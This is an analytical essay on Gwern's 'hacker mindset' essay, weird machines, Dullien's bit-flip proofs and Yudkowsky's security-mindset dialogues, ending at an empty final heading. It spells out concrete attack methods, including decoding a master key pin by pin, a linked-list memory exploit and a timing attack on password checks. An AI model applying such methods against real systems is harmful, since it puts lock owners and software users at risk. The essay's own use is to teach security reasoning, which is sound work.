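# Gwern's "Hacker Mindset" Essay and Security Mindset in AI

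## What does Gwern's essay say the hacker mindset is?

*On Seeing Through and Unseeing: The Hacker Mindset* is an essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous researcher and writer who publishes on his own website. It describes a way of looking at systems that Gwern finds in computer hackers, burglars, stage magicians and speedrunners (people who compete to finish video games as fast as possible). He says they all ignore what other people take a system to be and work with the parts it really consists of. Gwern calls this the hacker mindset or, interchangeably, the security mindset, a term the security writer Bruce Schneier also uses.

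Many readers know Gwern for his writing on AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Gwern*, credits him with being among the first to see how far language models would improve with scale. Given that reputation, the essay's date matters. Gwern's *‘insight porn’ directory*, an index page on his site, lists the essay under 2012. But the essay cites work from 2019 and 2020, and it opens as an expansion of a 2017 paper by Thomas Dullien on weird machines, the unintended computers that appear when a program's normal operations run on states its designer never meant to occur. The essay probably has the earlier date because it began as an appendix to Gwern's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a catalogue of systems that unexpectedly can run any program. The index also lists the catalogue under 2012, and a pointer now stands where the appendix used to be. Gwern calls his own writing "so incremental"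 in the site's *Changelog*. The present text is therefore a revised one, and it would be wrong to cite it as a forecast from 2012.

### The formula

An abstraction is a simplified description of a system that leaves out how the system works underneath. "File", "wall" and "permission" are abstractions. People need them because nobody could write a letter on a computer while thinking about voltages. Gwern agrees that abstractions are vital, and says they "always leak", meaning that the workings they leave out eventually become visible.

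Gwern's central formula describes a system W, "which pretends to be made out of a few Xs". (The people who build and use W do the pretending.) W actually consists of many Ys, which form "an entirely different system, Z". The hacker ignores the Xs, learns how Z works, and uses the Ys to change W at will. This works because W and Z are the same object described in two ways, so changing one changes the other.

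In Gwern's password example, W is a computer that keeps strangers out of an account. The Xs are "passwords", "lists" and "objects", and at that level the only way in is to know the password. The Ys are bits, which mean nothing by themselves, and Z is a machine that copies and alters bits by fixed rules. Gwern says only in general terms that moving some bits, rewriting others and reading one string differently can make the password irrelevant. A textbook case, which isn't from the essay, shows how this can happen. Suppose a program sets aside sixteen bytes for whatever the visitor types, and uses the next byte to record whether the password matched. That byte starts at zero, for "no", and the program changes it only on a match. If the program never checks the length of the input, a seventeenth character overwrites that byte, and any value other than zero counts as "yes". At the level of Xs,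 a wrong password can't approve itself, but it can here because the input and the record are stored in adjacent bytes.

Gwern takes the hotel example from Geoff Manaugh's book *A Burglar's Guide to the City*, which draws on the memoir of the burglar Bill Mason. W is the hotel's arrangement for keeping people out of the manager's office. The Xs are doors, locks, walls and corridors, and staff watched the office door too closely for Mason to use it. The Ys are sheets of drywall and the studs behind them. Z is a set of spaces separated by barriers, some strong and some very weak, and the door is often the strongest part. Mason broke into the suite next to the office, pushed aside the hangers in the closet, cut through the wall with a drywall knife, and left by the same hole.

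Gwern says that doors and walls are really atoms in a particular order, but Mason only needed to know that drywall is soft, and "drywall" is itself an abstraction. So the hacker only has to go one level down, not all the way to the bottom, provided that the protection people rely on is missing there. Gwern more or less grants this when he says it is "maps all the way down", and in some of his cases the attacker goes below even bits, to measure a computer's electricity and heat.

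### The mathematician and the lock

Gwern contrasts the hacker with the mathematician. A mathematician facing a complicated system tries to abstract away its accidental details to reach a simpler, truer description. A hacker treats no detail as accidental and finds the truer description in the messier level underneath. Given a program, the mathematician restates it more and more abstractly until its correctness is obvious, while the hacker would rather compile it into its most concrete form and run through every path it can take, looking for one that goes wrong.

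One of Gwern's favourite examples illustrates the formula with numbers, but it doesn't entirely fit this contrast. In *Cryptology and Physical Security*, Matt Blaze (2002), a computer scientist then at AT&T, applied code-breaking methods to ordinary door locks.

In a pin-tumbler lock, a row of spring-loaded pin stacks keeps the cylinder from turning until the key lifts the cut in every stack to the same line. A key is therefore a list of depths, one per pin, and a lock with P pins and D possible depths allows D^P different keys. Blaze's small example has five pins and four depths, which gives 4^5 = 1,024 keys. Six pins and ten depths give a million.

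In a typical master-keyed system, the locksmith gives the pin stacks a second cut. Say the tenant's key is 11111 and the master key is 44444. Each pin lines up at depth 1 or depth 4 regardless of the others, so the lock opens to all 2^5 = 32 combinations of 1s and 4s, including 11114 and 11141. The building's manager thinks of it as opening to only the tenant's key and the master key.

Anyone with one ordinary key and its lock can use this. Copy the key exactly except at the first pin, and try the other depths there: 21111, 31111, 41111. The last of these opens the lock, so the master key begins with a 4. (If none of them does, the master key has the same depth there as the tenant's.) Then repeat the procedure at the second pin, and so on along the key. Each pin costs at most D − 1 trials, so the whole master key costs at most

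P × (D − 1).

The small lock takes 15 trials, though it has 1,024 possible keys, and a lock with six pins and ten depths takes 54 out of a million. The attacker can file the same blank a little lower after each failure, so P blanks are enough, and Blaze puts the total cost below two dollars. He tried the method on real institutional systems with locks from five makers, and it produced the master key every time, generally within minutes. His fact sheet for lock owners, *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (Blaze, 2003), gives the typical number of trials as under fifty.

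The lock example fits all four letters: W is the master-key system, the Xs are two whole keys, the Ys are separate pin stacks, and Z is a row of independent checks. Gwern compares the lock to a password that an attacker can guess one letter at a time, and says that it computes "master OR ordinary" where people expected "master XOR ordinary" (one or the other, never a blend). Put a little more clearly, the "or" is in the wrong place. The owner wanted the lock to open only if every pin matches the tenant's key or every pin matches the master, but it opens if each pin matches either one.

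Blaze's way of finding the flaw doesn't fully fit Gwern's contrast. He proposes to consider the lock "in more abstract terms", as an oracle, a device that returns yes or no for each key someone tries. He sets aside lockpicking and the mechanical imperfections that pickers exploit, which are most of a lock's concrete details. Then he borrows a question that cryptographers ask early about any new cipher, which is whether an attacker can test one piece of the key without getting the rest right. He has to look at the pins to answer it, but the abstract model gives him the reason to look. He therefore moves toward both abstraction and concrete detail in the same argument, and he replaces one abstraction, the key as a single indivisible secret, with a better one. Gwern's contrast describes well what the two people want, a proof for one and a counterexample for the other, but it oversimplifies how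 they move between abstraction and detail.

### Expertise and unseeing

If familiar descriptions hide the parts, then people who know the descriptions best should have the most trouble. Gwern draws this conclusion. The more of the map you know, he writes, the worse the effect can be, "because you have more to unsee", whereas the fool walks right in, too ignorant to know that it's impossible. (He extends the thought to cats and to evolutionary AI.)

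The lock case is awkward for him here. After the *New York Times* reported the attack, locksmiths sent angry letters, most complaining both that everyone in the trade knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. Blaze (2003) reports in *Keep it secret, stupid!* hearing that the industry had known of the weakness for over half a century. Robert Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, wrote in the post *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed* that the techniques were more than a hundred years old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course on master keying. He recalled working out a hotel's master key during a locksmiths' convention in Las Vegas.

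This evidence is hearsay and one man's memory, and the Las Vegas trick was a different one. Darlington and his colleagues compared four or five keys from different floors, a method that Blaze's paper describes separately. Still, it all suggests that the experts knew about the flaw and that the people who missed it were the customers, who knew least about locks. Blaze himself was an expert in a neighbouring field, and by his own account he read everything about locks that he could find.

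In *How to walk through walls*, the essayist Henrik Karlsson takes up Gwern's idea and argues that people learn to see through a system only through long, hands-on practice with its details, and that they should avoid the conventional wisdom about how the work is done. His main example is the director Robert Rodriguez, who shot the feature film *El Mariachi* for $7,000 at 23, after a decade of editing home videos with two video recorders.

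The claim could therefore be narrowed to knowledge of the Xs, the official description, which can hinder people, since knowing the Ys, the mechanism, can only help. Gwern's formula requires the hacker to "understand how Z works", which the fool doesn't. Where the curse exists, it affects people who have learned the official description very thoroughly and the mechanism hardly at all. Plenty of educated people are in that position, so the claim still has some force, but it no longer applies to expertise in general.

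Gwern's remedy is to make the familiar thing strange. Writers miss their own typos because they know what the sentence should say, so editors advise them to read it aloud, print it out, leave it for a week or even read it upside down. People learning to draw have the same problem with faces, and can avoid it by copying the face from a mirror image. Each trick slows down recognition until people have to look at the letters or lines actually there. Gwern calls this "unseeing", which means deliberately ceasing to perceive the high-level object so that its parts become visible.

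Defamiliarizing is only part of the job, though. Someone who reads a page upside down will notice the Ys but learn nothing about what the Ys can do together. Anyone who takes a lock apart can see that the pins are separate, but Blaze also had to ask what follows from that, and defamiliarizing doesn't supply the question. Gwern also expects the effect to last ("what has been unseen cannot be seen"), which may be too optimistic, since proofreaders need the same tricks again for the next page.

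### How far the examples belong together

Gwern says in a footnote that "thinking outside the box" can be an instance of the hacker mindset "but often isn't", because many clever solutions add another layer or get rid of the system altogether. In the hotel example, a thief could buy the building to get into the office, or set up a fake courier service and have the manager send the valuables out. Both plans are ingenious, but they aren't examples of the hacker mindset because the thief learns nothing about the wall.

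By that standard, some of Karlsson's extensions of the idea don't qualify. Rodriguez saved money by working without a crew, which removes a system rather than exploiting its parts. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that he later made big-budget films by fairly conventional methods, so perhaps he was just short of money in 1991.

Some of Gwern's own examples also fit better than others. Memory corruption fits best, because everything a computer does depends on its bits, so an attacker who controls the bits can control what the computer does.

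Social engineering, or talking one's way past people, fits Gwern's account only when people behave like rules. Gwern says that "permission" and "authority" are imaginary, and that a guard is in effect a rule that admits anyone wearing the right badge. Often that's true, and then the trick works. But a guard, unlike a byte, understands permission and may get suspicious and phone upstairs to check. Karlsson makes the opposite argument about bureaucracy. Companies and governments present themselves as machines that follow rules, he says, but they are really people, so one should call and ask for a supervisor. Either view may be right about a given office on a given day. But if both count as seeing through to the true level, calling a level the true one tells us less than it seems to.

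The formula fits stage magic only if W is the spectator's perception, because the magician changes what the spectator believes, not the coins. The Xs are then whole, continuously moving objects, and the Ys are scattered glimpses. That is a fair reading, and Gwern does speak of "hacking object permanence". However, he also quotes the magician Teller, who explains that a trick fools people when its secret is far more trouble than the trick seems to be worth. Teller and his partner once spent weeks preparing to produce 500 live cockroaches from a top hat on a talk show. The audience misjudged how much work a sane person would put in, which is a mistake about effort and involves no lower level.

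Puns share little with exploits beyond the drop to a lower level. As Gwern says, a pun sends the listener from meanings down to sounds or letters and back up again. But if an exploit has to break a property that a system was meant to guarantee, puns aren't exploits, because nobody was relying on the sentence to have one meaning. The joker also gains no control over anything. Puns may well show that hackers enjoy changing levels.

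Gwern's definition is elastic enough that someone can name some Ys after any surprising success, but some observations would still count against it. A thief who guesses that the password is "password", or finds the key under the mat, uses the system exactly as its owner describes it. If most real break-ins were like that, seeing through abstractions would be a minor part of what successful intruders do. Gwern also claims that all these people share a habit of mind, so it should carry over between fields. Good speedrunners should learn lockpicking or card tricks faster than equally bright and diligent people who have never broken a game. Karlsson makes a similar claim, that having the mindset in one area makes it much easier to see the rest of reality in the same way. Neither he nor Gwern measures this. Blaze's move from ciphers to locks is a real case of transfer, but he carried across a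 specific technical question, which another cryptographer could have learned from a textbook. If speedrunners learned these skills no faster than others, Gwern would still have a good description of what many exploits have in common, but not of a habit of mind that the people behind them share.

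## Must every complex system contain exploits?

Gwern doesn't only say that many systems happen to have hidden ways in. Gwern says that these "backdoors" must exist "unless carefully engineered away", and he gives a reason. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. People rely on high-level properties, such as a file being off limits to anyone without permission.
2. Any full explanation of such a property ends at parts that lack it. Bits are neither permitted nor forbidden, and a circuit simply goes one way or the other.
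3. So nothing at the lower level protects the property by itself.
4. Therefore the lower level contains paths that violate the property, unless somebody has deliberately removed them.

Gwern doesn't quite say that the lower level leaves the property unprotected, but his conclusion depends on this claim. The idea that a property is ultimately explained by parts that lack it comes from physics. He quotes Heisenberg, who said that atoms can explain colour and smell only if they have neither.

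But a property can be missing from every part of a system and still always hold for the whole. For example, a door might have four switches and a circuit that opens it for exactly one of their sixteen settings. No wire in the circuit contains "permission", but anyone can try all sixteen settings in a minute and confirm that only one works. This test doesn't cover physical tampering with the circuit, which happens at a lower level. Whether the property holds depends on how the parts fit together. Gwern's argument leaves this out, but the theory of weird machines covers it.

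### Weird machines

The term "weird machine" dates from an invited talk in 2009, according to the speaker's bibliography, *What are Weird Machines?* The idea was that skilled attackers find a machine inside their target and program it with crafted inputs. In 2011 Thomas Dullien gave a talk on exploitation and state machines, and Sergey Bratus and colleagues published a short history of the idea, *Exploit Programming*. The term spread before it had a settled definition. In *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017), Dullien complained that people used it loosely, and he set out to define it precisely.

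Dullien starts with the machine the programmer has in mind, which he calls the intended finite-state machine. A finite-state machine has a set of states, a starting state, and rules that give the next state and the output for each state and input. Any real program fits this description because computers have finite memory, though the number of states may be enormous. The intended machine exists only as a design, so the programmer writes a program that makes an ordinary processor imitate it. Every program is therefore an emulator of the machine its author intended. Defining the intended machine is necessary because nobody can say what a bug is without saying what the program should have done.

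Dullien then sorts the processor's possible states into three groups, where a state is everything in memory plus the line of the program that runs next. Sane states represent some state of the intended machine. Transitory states occur partway through a legitimate step and always lead to a sane state, whatever anyone types. For instance, the program may have stored a password but not yet the secret that goes with it. All the others are weird states, which have no meaning in the design. The login program described earlier is in a weird state when its record is set to "yes" though nobody has typed the right password. Programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but faulty hardware can produce them too.

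A processor in a weird state keeps applying the routines that the programmer wrote for sane states. The weird machine is the combination of those routines and the weird states. Each input triggers one of the routines, so the attacker programs the machine by choosing which inputs to send. These inputs act as instructions, but nobody designed the instruction set, and the attacker has to work out what each instruction does. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that violates a security property. To use one, the attacker gets the target into a suitable sane state, moves it into a weird state, and then sends the inputs that cause the violation.

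### One flipped bit

Dullien's example is a server small enough to analyse completely. It stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret, both nonzero 32-bit numbers. When someone sends a new password with a secret, the server stores the pair. If the password is already in memory, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. The security property is that nobody can do better than guessing. If a defender stores a random pair, an attacker who sends n messages should have a chance of at most n / 2^32 of learning the secret, where 2^32 is about 4.3 billion.

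Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, flip any one bit in memory, and resume it. The attacker cannot flip bits in the first seven memory cells, which serve as the processor's registers (its working storage). Real attacks can flip bits too. In a Rowhammer attack, rapidly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows. Dullien and Mark Seaborn used this effect in 2015 to take over an operating system's kernel.

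Dullien wrote two versions of the server. The faster one uses linked lists, in which each record takes up three cells that hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. The attacker stores and retrieves a few pairs of his own until one of his records sits directly before the defender's and another contains its address, which is 6. He then flips the lowest bit of that address, turning 6 into 7, so the server starts reading the record one cell too late.

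| Cell | What the programmer intended | How the server reads it after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | attacker's password | skipped |
| 7 | attacker's secret | password |
| 8 | address of the next record | secret |
| 9 | defender's password | address of the next record |
| 10 | defender's secret | not part of this record |

The attacker chose the number in cell 7, so he can send it as a password. The server accepts it, prints the contents of cell 8, and deletes what it treats as a record. To delete a record, the server writes the address of the next free space, here 12, into the record's third cell. That cell is now cell 9, which holds the defender's password, so the password becomes 12. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the defender's secret.

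After the flip, he sends only ordinary requests, and the server never runs an instruction out of order. Dullien stresses this because many defences only try to stop attackers from diverting a program to the wrong instructions, and those defences would not stop this attack.

The slower version keeps its pairs in a flat array, two cells per pair, and searches through the array for every request. It has no addresses to corrupt. According to Dullien, a flip can do only five things to it:

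- change a password to one that isn't in use
- change a password to one that is already in the array
- change a secret to a different nonzero number
- change a secret to zero
- change a password to zero, which erases the pair

Only the duplicate password and the zero secret are weird states.

Dullien's proof shows how an attacker without the flip could achieve as much as one who has it, by sending more messages. Suppose the flip changes a stored password. If the attacker knew the old password, he could have retrieved the secret and stored it again under the new one. If he didn't, he doesn't know the new one either, because a random number with one bit flipped is still random. To put the password and secret back in the same cells, the attacker without the flip may first have to fill the empty places ahead of them with dummy pairs and remove those later, which takes up to 9,998 messages.

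The weird states don't help the attacker either. When two pairs share a password, the server returns whichever comes first in the array, and an imitator can get the same answers by storing one of the pairs under a spare password. When a secret is zero, the server prints 0, which anyone can also get by sending an invalid request. In every case, an imitator can make up for not having the flip by sending 10,000 extra messages.

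An attacker with the flip therefore succeeds with a probability of at most

(n + 10,000) / 2^32,

which for a short attack is about one in 430,000. Dullien claims a tighter limit, twice the normal odds of guessing, but counting messages this way establishes that only for attacks of at least 10,000 messages. The looser limit still leaves the attacker with very little.

In his proof, Dullien assumes that the attacker can flip only one bit, which can't be in the registers or the program, since the model stores these separately from the data. He also assumes that the server is secure as long as nobody corrupts its memory. He states two lemmas without proof, one of which is the list of five effects, and says readers can easily check them against the code. In the model, the attacker sees only what the server prints, so the proof doesn't cover the attacks Gwern mentions that measure electricity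 or heat.

Gwern's premise is true of both versions. Neither version's bits contain "permission", and both have states with no high-level meaning, but an attacker can extract the secret only from the linked-list version. So the premise shows that weird states exist, but not that an attacker can reach one, or that the program's routines will then do anything useful for him.

The designer can also affect how common weird states are. If someone filled the flat array with random bits, the chance that any two of its 5,000 passwords matched would be about 0.3%. Nearly everything the array could contain is therefore a legitimate set of pairs, and most corruption turns one legitimate set into another. In the linked-list version, a random 32-bit number is almost never the address of a record, because there are at most 5,000 records and 4.3 billion numbers. Dullien doesn't make this calculation, but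 he attributes the difference between the two versions to their data structures.

Gwern could reply that the flat array is a case where someone engineered the backdoor away. That's fair, but then his claim depends mostly on the exception introduced by "unless". The word "carefully" doesn't quite fit either, because the flat array is the cruder program, closer to what a beginner would write, and the care went into proving it safe.

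### The exception and the rule

Dullien doesn't consider the flat array typical. He writes in the same paper that when an attacker has enough time to prepare an exploit, "non-exploitability is the exception, not the rule", and that even a program that is little more than a linked list can be exploited. He also points to the experts' poor record. Many of them wrongly believed that attackers could do nothing useful with certain memory errors in the Sendmail mail server and the Apache web server, or with random bit flips in hardware. To call a bug harmless, an expert has to show, often for many different starting states, that no harmful program exists for a computer that nobody has programmed before.

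*Technical Perspective*, a commentary in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and calls exploitability a deep property of computing systems, of which programmers' errors are only the visible part. Fixing one error removes one way to reach a weird machine, but attackers will find others. For example, when Microsoft stopped Windows from running code placed on the stack (a region of memory where programs keep temporary data), attackers strung together pieces of code already in the program. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that exploit how processors run ahead of the program to save time, at first looked like quirks of one family of chips, but researchers now know of more than fifty families of such behaviour across modern processors.

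That is a good reason to expect exploits in the next complex system too. But people built all of these systems to be fast and full of features, and according to the commentary, designers could suppress the processor's weird machine by giving up complexity and speed. So Gwern's "must" seems to depend mostly on how much complexity and speed people are willing to give up, and less on levels of description.

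### Computing anything and reaching anything

Gwern's companion catalogue, *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, lists systems that are unexpectedly Turing-complete, meaning they can run any program, given enough time and memory. Turing-completeness is much easier to achieve than it sounds. Examples include the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, PowerPoint animations (if a user keeps clicking), and `mov`, a processor instruction that only copies data. People usually prove such results by building logic gates out of the system's parts, or by making it imitate something simple already known to be Turing-complete. A common choice is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The image format SVG can imitate Rule 110, so it is Turing-complete too.

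Gwern thinks this matters for security because it gives an attacker "an escape hatch" from a small, predictable system into one that could do anything. It also makes proofs harder, because no method can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program will finish, or settle most other questions about what it will do. People can still prove things about particular programs, but they lose the guarantees that come with a weaker language.

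The standard objection is that the ability to compute any function doesn't in itself give a program access to anything. In a Hacker News thread about Gwern's catalogue from April 2020, one reader pointed out that Turing-completeness doesn't let a program write to the disk or talk to the internet. Another commenter, evidently Dullien, said that Gwern had fallen for a common misconception by confusing the power to compute any function with the power to push a machine into states that should be unreachable. Dullien had made the same complaint in a 2018 blog post, *Turing completeness, weird machines, Twitter, and muddled terminology*. Durusau (2018), in *Someone is wrong on the Internet*, reprinted the post's opening, in which Dullien calls the misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machines" "harmful and confusing".

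The objection is right, because Turing-completeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be exploitable. The text editor Notepad++, an example from the thread, can run arbitrary programs through repeated search-and-replace, but those programs can only change the text. Browsers routinely run strangers' JavaScript, which is Turing-complete by design. Dullien's server is a finite-state machine, so it isn't Turing-complete, but one flipped bit is enough to make the linked-list version leak.

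Some readers defended Gwern on practical grounds. A program that handles sensitive data often already has network access, so an attacker who can run computations inside it may need nothing else. Gwern's current text is close to this view. In an earlier version, which the thread quotes, he warned that a hidden program could "take over its host". He has since removed that phrase and now makes the weaker but much better claim that hidden programs can be dangerous even if they never escape, because they can extract information or drive the host into untested states.

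In 2021, Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero analysed an attack on Apple's iMessage that required both computation and a memory bug. The attackers built a virtual computer out of the operations that an image format called JBIG2 uses for compression, but they also needed a separate memory overflow bug before they could use this computer to break into dissidents' phones.

### Counting flaws in 2026

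If hidden flaws are as common as Gwern believes, searching harder should uncover more of them, as it did in 2026. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) says that the majority come from old code in widely used products, some of it decades old.

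Attackers are known to have exploited only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck of 100,222 recorded vulnerabilities by 13 November and 1,363 exploited ones, or about 1.4%. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) explains that VulnCheck compares the flaws newly listed as exploited with the flaws published in the same period. A newly listed flaw may be years old, so the 1.4% isn't the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have exploited.

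The number of exploited flaws also depends on who counts them. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google found only 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of the year. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, shows 674 listings for eight months. The scoreboard never divides the exploited count by the published count, partly because more organisations can now register vulnerabilities, which raises only the latter.

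Whichever figure is right, a flaw that hasn't been exploited may still be exploitable. A flaw counts as exploited only if an attacker used it and somebody noticed. Attackers need just one way in, so they have little reason to try most of the others, especially in obscure products. Attackers also take time. Among the flaws that VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and listing was 80 days, and many of the autumn's flaws are newer than that. But researchers can register a vulnerability without building a working exploit, so some of the unexploited flaws may well be harmless. Dontje counted known attacks on only 3 of the 975 flaws that Microsoft announced in September.

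Dontje expects the numbers to level off and then fall once developers have cleared the backlog of flaws in old code and use AI to check new code as they write it. If that happens, most exploits will look like mistakes that people can remove, as Dullien's flat array suggests. If new kinds of flaw keep turning up in code that has passed those checks, the case that exploits are endemic to computing will be stronger.

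## How does the essay relate to Yudkowsky's security mindset?

Gwern and Eliezer Yudkowsky both quote a story about mail-order ants. Yudkowsky writes about the risks of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The story comes from Schneier's 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, in which he recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend. Instead of ants, the box held a card to fill in with an address where the company would send them. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote down.

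Schneier says that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset think about how to make them fail. (The editor of an entry on *security mindset* at the online forum LessWrong wasn't sure that he coined the term.) Several readers objected under his post that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another replied that engineers mostly plan for things like floods and lightning, which, unlike an intruder, don't look for the weak spot.

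Gwern and Yudkowsky use the ant story differently. Gwern quotes it under the heading "Confirmation Bias" and says that ordinary users check that their everyday cases work but forget to ask whether incorrect ones would work too. A customer who receives her ants, for example, concludes that the card works. Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate the easier of two skills that he thinks make up security mindset, and warns that people who notice the flaw the story describes may still lack the harder one.

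### Rare inputs and searches

Yudkowsky described the two skills in a pair of fictional dialogues in November 2017. In the first, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the philanthropist Amber asks the security professional Coral why keeping intruders out should be harder than preventing crashes.

Coral imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, of which only 10^100 make the program misbehave. A random input has about a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of triggering the fault. A machine receiving a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang would have processed fewer than 10^27, so the fault would never show up in testing or ordinary use. But someone who understands the program may be able to work backwards from the fault to an input that triggers it.

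When Amber concludes that the difficulty lies in facing a clever enemy, Coral replies that this is almost right, but that the optimization matters more than the adversary. Optimization here means any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. It can reach states that chance never would, whether or not anybody intends harm. And if the program has no bad inputs, it doesn't matter how smart the enemy is. Blaze's pin-by-pin attack on master-keyed locks is an example of optimization in this sense.

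### Hiding a key and hashing a password

Yudkowsky calls the easier skill ordinary paranoia, which means imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with this skill worries that an intruder will read the file of users' passwords, so she encrypts the file and hides the decryption key elsewhere on the disk. The intruder now has to steal both. Coral asks why the programmer doesn't hide seven keys in seven places, and Amber finds that silly but can't say why. More keys would add little protection because the thefts aren't independent. An intruder who has read both the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the whole disk, so he can get the other keys with almost no extra effort. The extra code for hiding them may even contain the bug that lets him in.

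Deep security, the harder skill, means removing assumptions from the argument that a system is safe. Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a number that is easy to calculate from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored number. An intruder who reads the entire file still doesn't have a password to type in. The hidden key protected users only as long as nobody could read the disk, and the argument for hashing doesn't need that assumption.

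Hashing relies on other assumptions, though, because the hash has to be hard to reverse and the passwords have to be hard to guess. A thief with the file can hash likely passwords on his own machine and look for matches. Coral would still protect the file, as a second line of defence, and would also "salt" the hashes. Yudkowsky explains salting in *AI safety mindset*, an article on the reference site Arbital. If the password is "rainbow", the computer picks a random string such as "Q4bL", stores it, and hashes "Q4bLrainbow". A thief's ready-made table of hashes of common passwords won't include that one. He can still try "rainbow" with the salt in front, so salting slows him down but doesn't make a weak password strong. Deep security in practice often means replacing a doubtful assumption with more reliable ones. Coral more or less agrees, saying that two true assumptions are better than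 one false one.

### Fifty bits

Amber asks how to learn the harder skill. Coral suggests, without much confidence, writing down the argument that a system is safe and then replacing every word that expresses a wish with a fact. Amber starts with the claim that the password is too hard to guess. "Too hard" won't do, because it depends on what the owner wants, and "enough entropy" has the same problem. (Entropy measures unpredictability in bits. A password drawn at random from 2^50 possibilities has 50 bits.) Coral was hoping for statements like these:

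- every password has at least 50 bits of entropy
- the system rejects attempts less than a second apart
- the attacker keeps going for less than a month
- the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once

If the one-second limit applies to each connection separately, a 30-day month allows

300,000 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10^11 tries,

which is just under the trillion that Coral allows for. There are 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, possible passwords, so the attacker's chance of guessing a given one is about 0.07%.

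The calculation works only if every password is equally likely, and "50 bits" doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a user picks "password" half the time and otherwise draws at random from 2^98 strings. The entropy is still 50 bits, but the attacker's first guess succeeds half the time. The one-second limit also stops helping if somebody steals the hashes, because the thief can test guesses on his own computer without it. At a billion guesses a second, he could try all 2^50 passwords in 13 days. Both gaps are hard to notice in "the password is too hard to guess" but fairly easy to find once the assumptions are written down, so Coral's exercise works even on Coral's own example.

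### Attackers and defenders

Gwern lists both dialogues among the external links at the end of his essay but doesn't discuss them, so it's unclear how much he took from them, if anything. Coral's exercise is nonetheless a kind of unseeing. Gwern tells people to look at the bits instead of perceiving "passwords" and "permission", and Coral tells Amber to count the attacker's tries instead of saying that he fails. According to Arbital, MIRI trained new researchers in a similar habit by having them write a simple program that would do something useful, or else destroy the world, if it ran on an impossibly powerful computer. Senior colleagues then argued about what the program would really do.

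Gwern and Yudkowsky also both take small anomalies seriously. One of Gwern's examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and NASA officials took the success of those flights as evidence of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Gwern quotes, compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. Gwern says the managers' whole picture of the seals was wrong, so slightly thicker rubber wasn't the answer.

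Yudkowsky's example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid asks whether the crash would help an attacker, while Coral takes it as proof that somebody's beliefs about the code are false. Companies that sent e-mail from made-up addresses at donotreply.com also held a false belief, that replies went nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq.

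An anomaly proves that the model is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show how badly. Gwern also mentions Mercury, whose orbit Newton's theory of gravity couldn't explain. But Uranus strayed from its predicted path too, and there Newton was right and astronomers hadn't yet found Neptune. Dullien's flat-array server could likewise enter states its author never intended, and an attacker gained almost nothing from them. Coral claims only that nobody now knows what the code might do, which is easier to defend. That's a good reason to fix every crash in an operating system or a space probe. Yudkowsky grants in Arbital that fixing every crash in a word processor may be a poor use of money.

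The two accounts differ over what to do with a system once its parts are visible. Gwern describes an attacker, for whom any detail may turn out to be useful, while Coral, like Gwern's mathematician, wants fewer details to worry about. Yudkowsky gives a reason on Arbital, using an analogy from logic. A bridge builder has to find a design that stands, but a cryptographer has to find one that withstands every attack, including those nobody has thought of.

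Like the bridge builder, a hacker needs to find only one thing that works, so poking at the parts until something breaks is a sensible method. A defender who did only that could go on for years without knowing whether she had finished. She needs an argument that covers attacks she hasn't imagined, such as Dullien's proof for the flat array, and people can check such an argument only if the system is simple.

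She also needs the hacker's eye, as another of Arbital's examples shows. A builder locks a computer in a fortress and proves that its program answers only "Yep" or "Nope", and never "Yep" to a wrong password. A cryptographer gets the password anyway by timing the replies. The program compares the two passwords one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes very slightly longer to fail. For a password of 20 lower-case letters, this reduces the candidates from 26^20, or about 2 × 10^28, to at most 20 × 25 = 500, though the cryptographer must repeat each one many times to average out network delays. Blaze's lock had the same kind of weakness. The builder's proof was correct, but it covered only the content of the replies, not their timing, and Gwern's hacker looks for such omissions.

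AI may change the balance between attackers and defenders. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, expects a more dangerous period at first, because models like Anthropic's Mythos are so good at analysing software. In the long run he thinks defenders will have the advantage, as AI gets better at writing secure code. He also expects the same kind of analysis to find loopholes in the tax code, which is also a series of algorithms. Legislators can't fix a tax code quickly, so attackers may keep their advantage there for longer.

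### Searches that should never run

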